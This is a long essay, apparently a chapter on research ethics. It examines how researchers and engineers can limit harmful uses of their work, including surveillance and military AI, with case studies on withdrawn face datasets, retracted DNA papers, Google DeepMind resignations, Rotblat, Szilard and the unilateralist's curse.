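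It is harder to hold the author's own government to a restriction. The government can agree to one and may honour it for years, as the Pentagon apparently did with Anthropic's, but it can also change the law or its own policy, or put pressure on the supplier. Technical control is better than wording alone because the government then needs the supplier's help to get round the restriction. In either case the government can still buy from a competitor, so a refusal like Anthropic's may do more to keep the supplier from taking part in a wrong than to prevent it.

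A researcher who gives work to a company is better protected by a contract that lets the researcher end the company's access than by the company's published principles, which it can rewrite. The contract helps only if the researcher is willing to enforce it and can afford a lawyer.

The tracking group's contract can forbid a hospital to share patients' movements with the police, but it can't protect the hospital from a court order. The group should therefore also set its software to delete the records after a day or so, because the police can't seize deleted records.

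## Withdrawing published work or changing research direction

A contract covers only the work that the tracking group still holds on its own servers, not an earlier version it has already posted online. If the group learns that a security ministry uses that version, it can retract the work by taking down the paper, code or data and telling people not to use it. It can also stop improving the method, or move to research that counters the harmful use, such as software that disguises faces in stored video.

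Retracting a paper withdraws the official version and may persuade journals and honest users to avoid the work, but a ministry that already uses the method still has its copy, and its engineers still know what they have learned. If the researchers stop improving the method, the ministry loses only their future improvements, which others may supply. Research on countermeasures can reduce the harm from copies already in use, provided that somebody adopts it.

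### Withdrawn face datasets

In April 2019 two large image collections, the Duke footage of students and Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, disappeared from their official websites. Microsoft had gathered about 10 million pictures of 100,000 people for face recognition research. In theory these people were all celebrities, but *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that some simply had to maintain an online presence.

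In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined what happened next. They searched for papers that cited either dataset or one of its derivatives, such as a cropped or relabelled copy or a model trained on the images. They read about a fifth of those papers, plus 400 on a third dataset that nobody had withdrawn, for a total of 946.

In the sample, papers published in 2020, the first full year after the withdrawals, used the Duke footage or its derivatives 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times. Scaling up to all the citing papers gives roughly 370 and 275 uses. The true numbers are probably higher, because the team did not know about every derivative.

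People could keep using the withdrawn datasets because copies remained available. Anyone could still download MS-Celeb-1M from two public archives, and 20 online repositories offered models trained on it. The team could not find the original Duke footage, but two derivatives still contained its images, and most researchers had been using derivatives rather than the original.

The study can't show how much people would have used the data without the withdrawals, and some of the 2020 papers probably came from projects that were already under way. It is also a poor test of what a clear public retraction could do. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed the dataset "because the research challenge is over". One of the Duke dataset's creators apologised, but not through official channels, and the dataset's web page stopped working. Users who missed the news had no notice telling them to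 stop. Microsoft's takedown also removed the licence, which had forbidden people to pass the images on.

Later evidence is mixed. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four software projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 repositories that Peng and colleagues had found. The two teams searched differently, so this may not be a real decline. In October 2026, more than seven years after Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, Wei, Yu and colleagues built a test set from four large face collections, including one derived from it (*How Private is Private?*). They used the test set to compare ways of protecting privacy by altering a face so that software can't recognise the person.

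Some critics of such datasets oppose withdrawing them. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of a huge collection of images and captions, argues that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards, because it does little about the underlying problems and makes the data harder to study. This is a good objection when companies have already trained products on the data, since outsiders need it to find out what is wrong with those products. The creators could meet this need without an open download by keeping a copy for approved auditors. They could also leave a page online explaining why everyone else should stop using the data.

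Retracted papers also remain in use. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) found that other researchers had cited 53% of a random sample of 397 retracted papers at least a year after retraction. But the median paper had only one such citation, and the study had no comparison group to show how many it would have had without the retraction. Gracia also estimated that a public collection of papers for training language models contains about 12,200 retracted ones, and that nothing in the collection mentions the retraction for 79% of them. A model trained on it could give a withdrawn method to someone who would never see the journal's notice.

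### Papers on the DNA of Uighurs and Tibetans

Yves Moreau, a computational biologist at the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium, has tried to get journals to retract a class of papers that use DNA collected from an ethnic group in China to record how common certain genetic markers are in that group. Police can use these figures to estimate how likely a DNA match is to be a coincidence. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Signs of forced consent*, Moreau found that more than 20% of published research in this field in China from 2011 to 2018 focused on Uighurs, who make up less than 1% of the population. Police or judicial officials co-authored many of the papers. Moreau argued that people living under heavy surveillance might not have been free to refuse a blood sample.

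By August 2020 he had a dossier of roughly 80 papers (Retraction Watch, 2020). In March 2021 he wrote to the editor of *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* about 13 papers, later extended to 18. In *Ethics in editorship*, Veltman (2025), who was on the journal's editorial board, recounts that the editor gave no clear response, eight board members resigned, and the publisher, Wiley, began an investigation that lasted almost three years. Wiley retracted all 18 papers in February 2024.

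Those 18 made up most of the campaign's total. Journals had retracted 12 of the 96 papers in question by January 2024, according to Nature's *Unethical studies on Chinese minority groups are being retracted* (2024), so Wiley's decision brought the number to 30. At least three more retractions of this kind followed:

- In June 2024 *Scientific Reports* retracted a study of four populations in Xinjiang. The *Retraction Note* (2024) on the paper by Zhan, Adnan and colleagues explains that a police officer may have been present when the team collected blood. Two of the authors disagreed with the retraction.
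- In November 2025 a Uighur study followed, according to a retraction notice in *Forensic Sciences Research* (2025). The publisher could not establish whether the work had needed ethical approval.
- In December 2025 a retraction notice from Frontiers (2025) withdrew a study of the Qiang, another minority.

The count was therefore at least 33 at the end of 2025. It is unclear whether Moreau prompted the last two, or whether the first 30 include a March 2024 retraction in *Frontiers in Genetics*. Not all 33 concern Uighurs or Tibetans. One of Wiley's 18, for example, is a study (2024) of Han Chinese, the country's majority.

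Journals generally attributed these retractions to problems with consent or ethical approval, rather than to what the police might do with the results. This limits how far other researchers can follow the example. Redmon's papers on YOLO reported sound results, and a journal would not normally retract a sound paper because its author had come to dislike its uses.

Retraction also has little effect on the police, who have their own DNA database. Even the published data can remain available after a paper is retracted. In December 2021 the journal *Human Genetics* retracted a study of nearly 38,000 men from across China, with the agreement of both lead authors. By then other researchers had used its findings in more than two dozen papers, and people could still search the men's genetic profiles online, according to The Intercept (2021). Wiley did better by withdrawing the data along with the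 papers. However, removing data leaves minorities less well represented in genetic databases, including those that researchers use for other purposes.

The campaign has had more effect on publishers. MDPI rejected Moreau's complaints about seven papers in one of its journals, but in 2021 it began requiring extra scrutiny for studies of vulnerable groups. According to Nature, Moreau argues that retraction denies researchers credit for such work and keeps journals from being complicit in it. A police laboratory that can't publish abroad can still collect DNA, but it becomes a less attractive partner for foreign scientists.

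### Redmon and the YOLO family

Redmon stopped doing computer-vision research, although he had loved the work. He retracted nothing and left his papers and code online. In posts from February 2020, he wrote that for most of graduate school he had believed that science was apolitical and that research was good whatever its subject, but that he now considered this a myth.

Other developers quickly released new versions of YOLO without him. Alexey Bochkovskiy, who had maintained a popular version of Redmon's code for years, published YOLOv4 with two colleagues that April. In June the company Ultralytics released YOLOv5, which was easier for ordinary programmers to use. The Chinese delivery company Meituan produced YOLOv6 in 2022. Other groups brought out further versions almost every year, and by early 2026 Ultralytics had released YOLO26.

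Another version of YOLO came from Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition company that the US government had put on a trade blacklist in October 2019 over its alleged role in the surveillance of Uighurs. In July 2021 its researchers published YOLOX, which they presented as better than the existing YOLO models. Megvii was the kind of user Redmon had worried about, and it could improve the method on its own.

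Most of this would probably have happened even if Redmon had stayed. YOLOv4's developers must have begun before he announced his decision, so they weren't stepping in to replace him. He might have produced something better in the two years between the third and fourth versions, but rival object-detection methods kept improving too. By 2020 any one person's next improvement was highly replaceable, much more so than the original YOLO had been in 2015.

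Redmon was already well known when he stopped, but Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) faced the question at the start of their careers. In their first month as graduate students, they write in *Abstracted Away*, they read news reports about military uses of computer vision and the patent study that linked vision research to surveillance. Each was working to advance AI in a different area, and they began to worry that any work to improve AI would make them complicit.

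Senior researchers advised Raman and colleagues to build "ethical" versions of the same technology, which they thought assumed that somebody was bound to build it anyway. Others warned that their peers might come to see each of them as merely the "ethics person" and discount their technical skills. Following the usual research agenda would have made academic careers in computer science easier to reach, but they decided not to give up their ethical concerns. They found support in an interdisciplinary group of technology scholars based at Stanford's Graduate School of Education.

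Their account is based on 16 hours of recorded discussion among the three of them and leaves out details that might identify anyone, so readers can't check how typical it is. They don't claim that it applies to everyone. But the advice they received was right that a student who changes direction may lose a supervisor, a publication record, and the standing to criticise the field as an expert.

### Choosing problems by whom they empower

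In a lecture at the Asiacrypt conference in December 2015 and in an essay, *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, argued that his colleagues should change direction together. Two years earlier, Edward Snowden had revealed how much of the world's communications the NSA was collecting. Rogaway thought academic cryptography's failure to do more to prevent such surveillance was an indictment of the field.

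Phillip Rogaway argues that cryptography "rearranges power" because it determines who can read a message, who can forge one and who has to trust whom. Choosing a research problem therefore helps decide who gains power, even if the researcher thinks of the problem as pure mathematics. In his view, mass surveillance was shifting power from ordinary people to states and companies, so cryptographers should give more weight to problems whose solutions would shift it back.

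One of Rogaway's examples is identity-based encryption, which lets people send someone a secret message using only the recipient's email address or a similar identifier. This is convenient, but a central authority issues the private keys, which gives whoever runs it the power to read everybody's messages. By contrast, Rogaway recommended work on messaging systems whose users don't have to trust the server, and on encryption keys so large that an intruder could not copy them out of a computer unnoticed.

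The most obvious objection is that encryption also empowers criminals. James Comey, then director of the FBI, argued that it left investigators unable to read evidence they had a legal right to see. Rogaway replies that this view treats privacy as a merely personal good, to be traded against everyone's security, when a society also needs privacy for dissent and political change. That is a good argument against bulk surveillance, but it is less convincing about a kidnapper's phone, and gangs that lock up hospitals' files for ransom use encryption too. Because the weak are not always in the right, a researcher who asks whom a result empowers also has to ask what those people are likely to do.

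Others may object that nobody can tell whom theoretical work will empower. Rogaway was sceptical of the promises made about fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. Apple now uses a form of homomorphic encryption so that an iPhone can look up an unknown caller without revealing the number to the server. If cryptographers had followed his test strictly in 2015, they might have neglected this work. But he was asking researchers to give social value more weight, not to abandon everything without an immediate use, and his test is easier to apply to systems such as identity-based encryption, where the design determines who holds the keys.

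A third objection is that surveillance is a political problem, and that governments can get round encryption by hacking a phone or ordering a company to help. This is true, but hacking phones one at a time costs much more than collecting everything that passes through a cable. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished encrypting the messages of more than a billion users so that even the company could not read them. A ministry tapping the network could still learn who was writing to whom, but not what they wrote. The project shows how much countervailing work can achieve when one company can install the defence for everybody, though it is not evidence that Rogaway persuaded anyone, because it had begun before his lecture.

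Computer vision has fewer opportunities of this kind. A hospital that wants to protect its patients can use the methods that Wei and colleagues compared to hide identities in its video, but a ministry has no reason to apply them to its own cameras. Research on these methods is also immature. Wei and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and counted over 60 datasets and 20 measures of success, which made it hard to tell which methods protected people best. Testing the methods also requires good face-recognition software, so this work still depends on some of the research it is meant to counter. The tracking group might do more good by testing the systems that the police already use and giving the error rates to the courts.

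### Prevention, refusal and public signal

Withdrawing published work has a poor record of preventing harm. The face datasets remained available, the police kept their DNA database, and Redmon's departure had no visible effect on YOLO. Withdrawal should work better soon after release, before many people have copies, or when users depend on the author for updates. Stopping research can also delay a field that has only two or three capable groups. In a field as crowded as object detection, a researcher's time would usually be better spent on a defence that somebody has agreed to use.

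Withdrawal can still be justified as a refusal to be complicit. If Redmon wanted to stop contributing to military vision systems, he succeeded, regardless of what Megvii did later. Stopping doesn't undo a researcher's earlier contributions, but it keeps them from knowingly supplying improvements. Researchers have a similar reason to take down an official download even when copies exist elsewhere, because keeping it online would continue to supply new users. That reason is weaker when most of those users are hospitals with no alternative.

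A public signal works only if people know what it means. Microsoft's explanation did not mention consent or surveillance, so researchers' later use of its dataset does not show that they would have ignored a clear warning. Moreau's campaign produced publicly stated reasons and at least one policy change. Redmon's explanation got wide attention, but nobody has measured whether it changed what other researchers worked on. A published study of the field helped change the plans of Raman and colleagues, and writing it did not require withdrawing any work.

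Such a signal can also have a drawback. If the researchers who worry most about surveillance leave computer vision, those who worry less will review its papers and train its students. Researchers keep more of their influence if they stay in the field and work on countering the harm. Rogaway remained a cryptographer, so he could make his argument to the people whose choice of problems he wanted to change.

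## Staying with or leaving an employer that serves the harmful use

Rogaway could stay in cryptography and still choose his own problems because he worked at a university. Researchers in companies have less choice. Suppose an engineer from the tracking group takes a job with a firm that sells the algorithm to hospitals, and a year later the firm signs a contract with the security ministry. The engineer works only on the hospital version, but the ministry's version uses much of the same code. The engineer can carry on, object from inside or resign.

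### Reasons for staying and for leaving

People who stay tend to say that they can influence the employer, that they will learn its plans, and that a replacement would have fewer scruples. People who leave say that they have stopped contributing to the harm, that others take principles seriously only when someone gives something up for them, and that they can now speak freely. Any of these reasons may be true, but people also have a motive to believe them, since staying keeps their salary and leaving helps them think well of themselves. One safeguard is to restate each reason as a prediction that could turn out false.

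| Reason | Prediction | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay for influence | A named decision will come out differently because the employee is there | The decision comes out as the company's leaders first wanted |
| Stay for information | The employee will hear of a harmful plan in time to act | The employee reads about it in the news |
| Stay to keep out someone worse | A successor would do things that the employee refuses to do | The employee has not refused anything |
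| Leave to stop contributing | None of the employee's new work will reach the harmful user | The next employer has the same customer |
| Leave for credibility | The company or its customers will take the next objection more seriously | They carry on exactly as before |
| Leave to speak freely | The employee will say something useful that was impossible to say inside | An exit agreement forbids it, or colleagues already say it and keep their jobs |

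The argument about a worse replacement, which the older chemist made to George, also applies to companies. When Google did not renew its Project Maven contract in 2019, Palantir took the work, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

Whether leaving ends a researcher's contribution to the harmful use depends on the next job. By May 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to Pentagon terms similar to Google's (Fortune, 2026). A Google researcher who objected to those terms and moved to one of these companies would soon have the same problem.

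### Rotblat leaves the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he explained that he had feared a German atomic bomb and thought that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using one. He recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Towards the end of the year, he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme. This removed his reason for being there, so he asked to leave, and he left on Christmas Eve.

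Rotblat's departure ended his own contribution but apparently did nothing to slow the project, which tested a bomb less than seven months later. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. Other scientists at Los Alamos therefore had no example to follow. Rotblat wrote that many of them were simply curious to see whether the calculations were right, and wanted to leave any debate about using the bomb until after the test.

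Joseph Rotblat gained credibility long after he left the Manhattan Project. He moved into medical physics, helped found the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons in 1957, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash in 1995. His case gives little reason to expect that resigning will make an employee influential within a few months.

### Turner's attempt to stop Google's Pentagon deal

Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026) is the fullest account of a recent attempt to change an employer from inside. It is one participant's account and leaves out some important conversations.

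Alex Turner's campaign began in January 2026, after US Department of Homeland Security officers shot and killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within the department. By late February he was mainly trying to stop Google from letting the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. He doubted that Google would care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit, because he thought its AI work depended on a few people who were hard to replace. He chose one of them, Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini's development. In 2018 Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind had signed a pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

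Turner first looked for help outside the company. At a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, he asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against such weapons for a decade, to make a statement supporting Anthropic. Russell agreed to do so if time allowed, and on stage called the Pentagon's behaviour an "extortion racket". The association promised to poll its members on a joint statement, but Turner says neither the poll nor the statement appeared. One reason its interim director gave him was that Anthropic had already refused to back down. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, decided not to make a statement, and Turner doesn't know why.

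Turner had more success with Dean. In March he persuaded Dean to sign an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders advise a court, supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. Turner says he was responsible for eight of the 18 signatures from Google DeepMind. Later that month, the *New York Times* reported, in an article Turner quotes, that these signatures added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google. The officials also remembered that the company had dropped a military contract after staff protests in 2018.

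Turner had drafted a framework for government contracts that included a review body, and over lunch on March 17 he proposed that Dean head that body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner won't say what else they discussed. On April 1 Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework. Some of their junior colleagues seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months, and the senior staff never gave him one. Meanwhile, managers kept assuring him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal, although he had circulated a memo explaining why he thought it would.

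On April 27 the press reported that Google had signed. Hours earlier, more than 600 employees had publicly asked it not to sign, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Turner found out from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. He left the company on June 9 without another job.

### The reasons that Google and Hassabis gave

According to Turner, Hassabis defended the company's position by saying that it needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. He also maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles", but Turner points out that Hassabis himself had announced the removal of Google's bans on weapons and surveillance work. Hassabis may have meant that the principles still had the same purpose, even though the rules had changed.

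Hassabis preferred personal influence to formal safeguards. When DeepMind's founders sold it to Google in 2014, the agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. Hassabis later tried to secure a semi-independent structure for DeepMind, but Google refused. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis told his biographer he then put his energy into "creating real trust". He wanted to help decide safety issues when they came up. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner adds that Hassabis doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis.

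Hassabis has a point about boards, which can be timid, badly informed or easy to replace. Turner replies in the same essay that an executive faces the same crisis with less transparency and more to lose, including shares, friendships and a self-image tied to the company.

The argument about democracies is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't settle which terms to accept. Turner grants for the sake of argument that the United States must adopt military AI to keep up with authoritarian rivals. Even so, Google could have supplied it for some purposes and refused others. He accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would have provided its models anyway. But Google could have walked away, and he thinks a second large company's refusal might have encouraged others.

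### Departures after the deal

Several employees have said publicly that they resigned over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). One was René Mayrhofer, a director working on Android security. Collins (2026) took the headline *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* from his complaint.

Dean's departure, announced on August 5, is much harder to interpret. He was leaving after 27 years to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, another senior engineer. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the two were leaving on good terms, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams* (2026), and Google is investing in the new company. Nobody involved has publicly linked the move to the Pentagon. Turner welcomed it as honouring the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information showed the deal was the reason. If Dean left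 for other reasons, he still stopped working on Gemini, but the Pentagon and his colleagues learned nothing about the pledge from his departure.

On the same day, Hassabis gave up his post as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman. He also became chief scientist of Google's parent company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that staff wondered whether he would keep any real influence over DeepMind's direction. He may have kept a good deal, but anyone who puts up with bad decisions now to have influence later is assuming that they will still have the position when they need it.

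Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned on October 20. Her own work, which aimed to route electricity through power grids more efficiently, had little potential for harm, but she objected to what the rest of the company did. While on maternity leave, she had learned more about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli state. Google has said that this work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. Liguori believed it made the company complicit in genocide in Gaza, and came to describe her own project as "building the nice face of the devil" (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*).

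She tried to change things from inside for about eight months. She wrote to her immediate colleagues and asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She also posted news articles in internal channels, and she says the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" for breaking its rules on aggressive language. Biddle (2026) recounts in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday until she formally resigned. Her resignation letter went beyond the two contracts, saying that she no longer expected the technology to do society more good than harm.

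Under Kutz's principle, whether Liguori took part in Google's military work depends on what larger project her own work belonged to. A grid project is not a step towards a weapon, but she thought that a team devoted to "AI for good" helped make the company look respectable, which would be a different kind of contribution. Her view is plausible, but the effect is hard to measure, and counting it as participation would also implicate anyone whose good work reflects well on the company.

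### How much one lost test proves

Turner concludes that people should stop telling themselves that holding a position inside a company lets them change what it does. He thinks the Pentagon deal may have been the clearest red line that Gemini will ever face. People who had pledged not to support autonomous weapons held senior posts, and they had a detailed counter-proposal available. The contract still gave no binding concession to employees with ethical concerns. Turner asks when these people could win one if they couldn't then.

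Outsiders may not be able to see a researcher's influence, though. Without Hassabis, Google might have signed earlier or taken on work that it in fact refused. Turner allows that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse, but says the terms were close to the worst he had imagined. Turner also infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to resign, but Dean may have done so without winning better terms.

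Turner's campaign is some evidence for staying. If the *New York Times* report is right, a few Google employees' signatures on a brief made Pentagon officials warier of the company, at least for a time. An outsider could have signed too, but the officials worried that Google's own staff might make it back out. The 2018 protests, in which several people resigned, were still affecting negotiations eight years later, so the resignations may have made those who stayed more credible.

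The clearest test was unusually hard because the Pentagon had just tried to cut Anthropic off from its suppliers and customers for insisting on two restrictions. An executive with enough influence to cancel a small contract might well lose an argument over such restrictions.

Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of an ethics review. Turner credits the company for this but argues that such a review works only when the company knows what a customer wants the technology for. Under an "any lawful purpose" contract, nobody has to tell Google that Gemini helped to choose a target. This seems right. The drone decision is evidence that objections can succeed when a contract states its purpose, though nothing public shows that Hassabis's or Dean's presence was decisive.

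Some invented numbers show how much a defeat should change an employee's mind. Suppose the employee thinks there is a 60% chance that a senior ally has real influence. An ally with influence would win a binding term half the time in a case this hard, and without influence such a term would appear only 5% of the time. If none appears, the chance that the ally has influence falls to

(0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 44%.

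A second defeat of the same kind, if independent of the first, reduces the figure to 29%. But if the case had been easy enough for an influential ally to win nine times out of ten, a single defeat would have reduced it from 60% to 14%. Turner and his critics therefore disagree largely about how winnable the Pentagon case was. Given the pressure on Google, the defeat alone doesn't justify his conclusion that trying to influence an employer from inside doesn't work. But it does leave those who stay with the burden of naming something their influence has achieved.

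The removal of Google's bans in 2025 is hard to fit into this calculation because Hassabis helped to announce it. At least in public, he had stopped making that argument rather than lost it. He may have had good reasons, such as the war in Ukraine or competition with China. But people can also come to share the views of those they set out to influence, and it is difficult for them to tell whether this has happened or they have learned something.

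Turner also makes an argument that doesn't depend on influence. A pledge not to support autonomous weapons is a promise, and a promise is supposed to bind even when breaking it would do no harm. He thinks signers who remain at Google should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold to it, or quit. A signer could answer that selling a general-purpose model without banning its use in autonomous weapons is different from supporting those weapons. Turner's reply is that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility", since Google agreed to terms under which it would not know how its model was used. Either way, it seems fair to ask signers for a public explanation, since they made the pledge publicly.

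### Four rules and how they fail

The first rule is to set a red line before there is a contract to defend or a bonus to lose. It should name an event that the employee can observe and what they will do when it happens. The engineer at the tracking firm might write, "If the ministry gets the matching code without a term that lets us switch it off, I will resign within 60 days", and give a copy to a friend outside the firm. Rotblat had something close to this, because he knew exactly which danger justified his work and noticed when it had passed. The 2018 pledge was much vaguer, because it didn't define support or commit anyone to resigning.

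A red line fails when the employer approaches it in small steps, none of which crosses it, or when secrecy hides the crossing. It can also be in the wrong place. For example, an engineer who swore off all military work in 2018 might reasonably have reconsidered when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A sensible precaution is to make any change to the line in writing, with reasons, and at a time when the employer isn't asking for one.

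Someone who stays for influence should also write down what would show that they have it. "By October the firm will publish its error rates" is a better test than "Leadership listens to me", which is too easy to satisfy, because it could turn out to be false. Turner's managers could have used the prediction that Google would not sign the deal as such a test, and they would have learned something from it in April. This rule fails when people choose predictions that would come true without them, or claim credit for decisions that had other causes. It also undervalues preventive work, since there is no evidence of a bad contract that nobody ever proposed. A private record of what the employee asked for, and when, helps with the first two problems but not much with the third.

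The next step is to set a date for reviewing the decision. Staying requires no action, so people can do it for years without deciding to, and each disappointment looks too small to resign over. The date should fall before the employer makes the decision that matters. Turner knew that the Pentagon had given its AI suppliers until early July to accept its terms, which is why he objected when policy staff talked of taking months. Google signed more than two months before that deadline, so even a well-chosen date can come too late. The employee may also reach the date and give the employer more time, which is harder to do after promising to explain the decision to somebody who doesn't work there. The review also requires a real option to leave, which can depend on savings and visa status.

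An employee should normally use internal and legal channels before resigning or going to the press. Managers sometimes don't know about a problem, and a written objection makes it harder for them to claim ignorance later. Turner wrote to executives, lawyers and policy staff, and did not speak to journalists during the campaign, even off the record. But an internal process can be so slow that the decision is made before it finishes, as happened with his framework. Protest inside a company is also risky. In 2024, Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government, according to Obsolete.

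The law protects workers who speak out less than people expect. In Britain, an employer can't use a contract to stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which covers matters such as crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health and safety. A lawful contract that an employee finds immoral may involve none of these. Revealing classified information can be a crime whatever the motive. Anyone thinking of quoting internal documents should see a lawyer first, preferably before signing anything when they leave.

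People who resign are not always free to speak, either. Google employees sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company, and Liguori spoke out without knowing whether Google would sue her. Breese reports that in early November, about two weeks after she resigned, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the agreement against workers who criticised it after leaving. Some people can criticise an employer without leaving. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told a reporter in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the Pentagon deal, and he still worked there when Turner published his essay in July.

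## Acting jointly with other researchers

A company can usually replace one researcher who refuses a project, and a rival can often publish what one researcher keeps back. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* argues that institutions that turn down military money or restrict the use of their work lose ground to competitors that do neither, so the less scrupulous institutions come to lead the field. Researchers can avoid much of this by holding back together, but first they have to get everyone whose cooperation they need to agree.

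### Szilard and the French group

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried to arrange such an agreement in 1939. German chemists had just discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom. Szilard saw that if each split released neutrons, they could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was likely to look for those neutrons. He warned that such bombs would be particularly dangerous "in the hands of certain governments" and mentioned the idea of keeping results out of the journals. Joliot-Curie did not answer.

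Within weeks, physicists in both cities found the neutrons. The French group reported its result in *Nature* on 18 March. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi, who disliked secrecy, to hold back the New York results, and at the end of March an ally cabled Paris to propose that physicists still send papers to journals, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. The French replied that this was reasonable but came too late, because the American press already had news of similar work in Washington. The New York physicists then published too. On 22 April the French group estimated that each split released about 3.5 neutrons, more than enough for a chain reaction. Two days later, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about a possible new explosive.

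Szilard's plan needed all the capable groups to agree to withhold their results, so one refusal was enough to end it. The French group was racing to be first, and nobody could promise that every other laboratory would hold back.

A similar plan worked better in 1940, when American physicists set up a committee to vet papers on fission and most of their colleagues cooperated. Fermi and Szilard withheld their finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. Physicists in Germany tested less pure graphite, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them down. The comparison with 1939 is imperfect, because war had changed many physicists' minds and their governments now wanted secrecy. In 1942, however, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing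 work on fission and inferred that there was a secret project.

### The unilateralist's curse

Nobody in Paris wanted to help Germany build a bomb. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that harmful releases can become likely even when everyone involved means well. Suppose that releasing a result would do more harm than good, and that *n* researchers could each release it. Each tries to judge the matter honestly but has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding that release is good. The chance that one researcher gets it right and holds back is 1 − *p*. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A single release is enough, so the chance that it happens is

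1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 0.1, this is 10% for one researcher, 41% for five and 65% for ten.

In the fuller version of the model, *p* depends on how bad the release would be. Each researcher's estimate is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each researcher has a 16% chance of thinking it positive, and the chance that at least one releases the result is about 50% with four researchers and 82% with ten. If the true value is −2, *p* falls to about 2%, and the chance of release with ten researchers falls to 21%. The curse is therefore strongest for moderately harmful results, about which honest people can easily disagree.

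Real researchers read the same papers and share many assumptions, so their mistakes aren't fully independent. If all ten always erred together, the chance of release would be no higher than for one researcher. With *p* at 0.1, the chance for ten colleagues is probably between 10% and 65%.

Joseph Rotblat, who later left the Manhattan Project, also realised in 1939 that a chain reaction was possible, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that a German bomb was a greater danger than speaking, and he confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say that this triggered Britain's bomb project. That probably gives him too much credit, since historians usually trace the project to a 1940 memorandum by the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. Still, one physicist's silence could achieve little when several others had the same knowledge.

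### Talking, adjusting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this.

One option is for the researchers to talk to each other. If the tracking group knows that two other laboratories have methods that work at night, the three can compare what they know about likely users. This may remove the disagreement, but often the researchers don't know who else has the result, or can't discuss it without revealing it.

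Researchers can also each adjust their own judgement, as sensible bidders do at an auction. The highest bidder tends to be the one who has overestimated the prize the most, so experienced bidders offer less than they think it is worth. A researcher who is about to publish should imagine being the only one of five who thinks it safe, and ask what the other four might have noticed. In one version of a model of this problem, a researcher acting alone should release anything with an estimated value above zero. If two researchers could release it, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four could, at least 1. Researchers can use this method without communicating, but they can rarely put such numbers on real decisions.

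The last is to defer, which means keeping one's own opinion but letting the group decide. Researchers can follow an existing law or custom, or hold a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each can try to predict how a vote would go. Even an absurd rule, such as letting only the tallest of five researchers decide, cuts the chance of a wrongful release from 41% to 10%. A majority vote cuts it to under 1%, because at least three of the five would have to be wrong.

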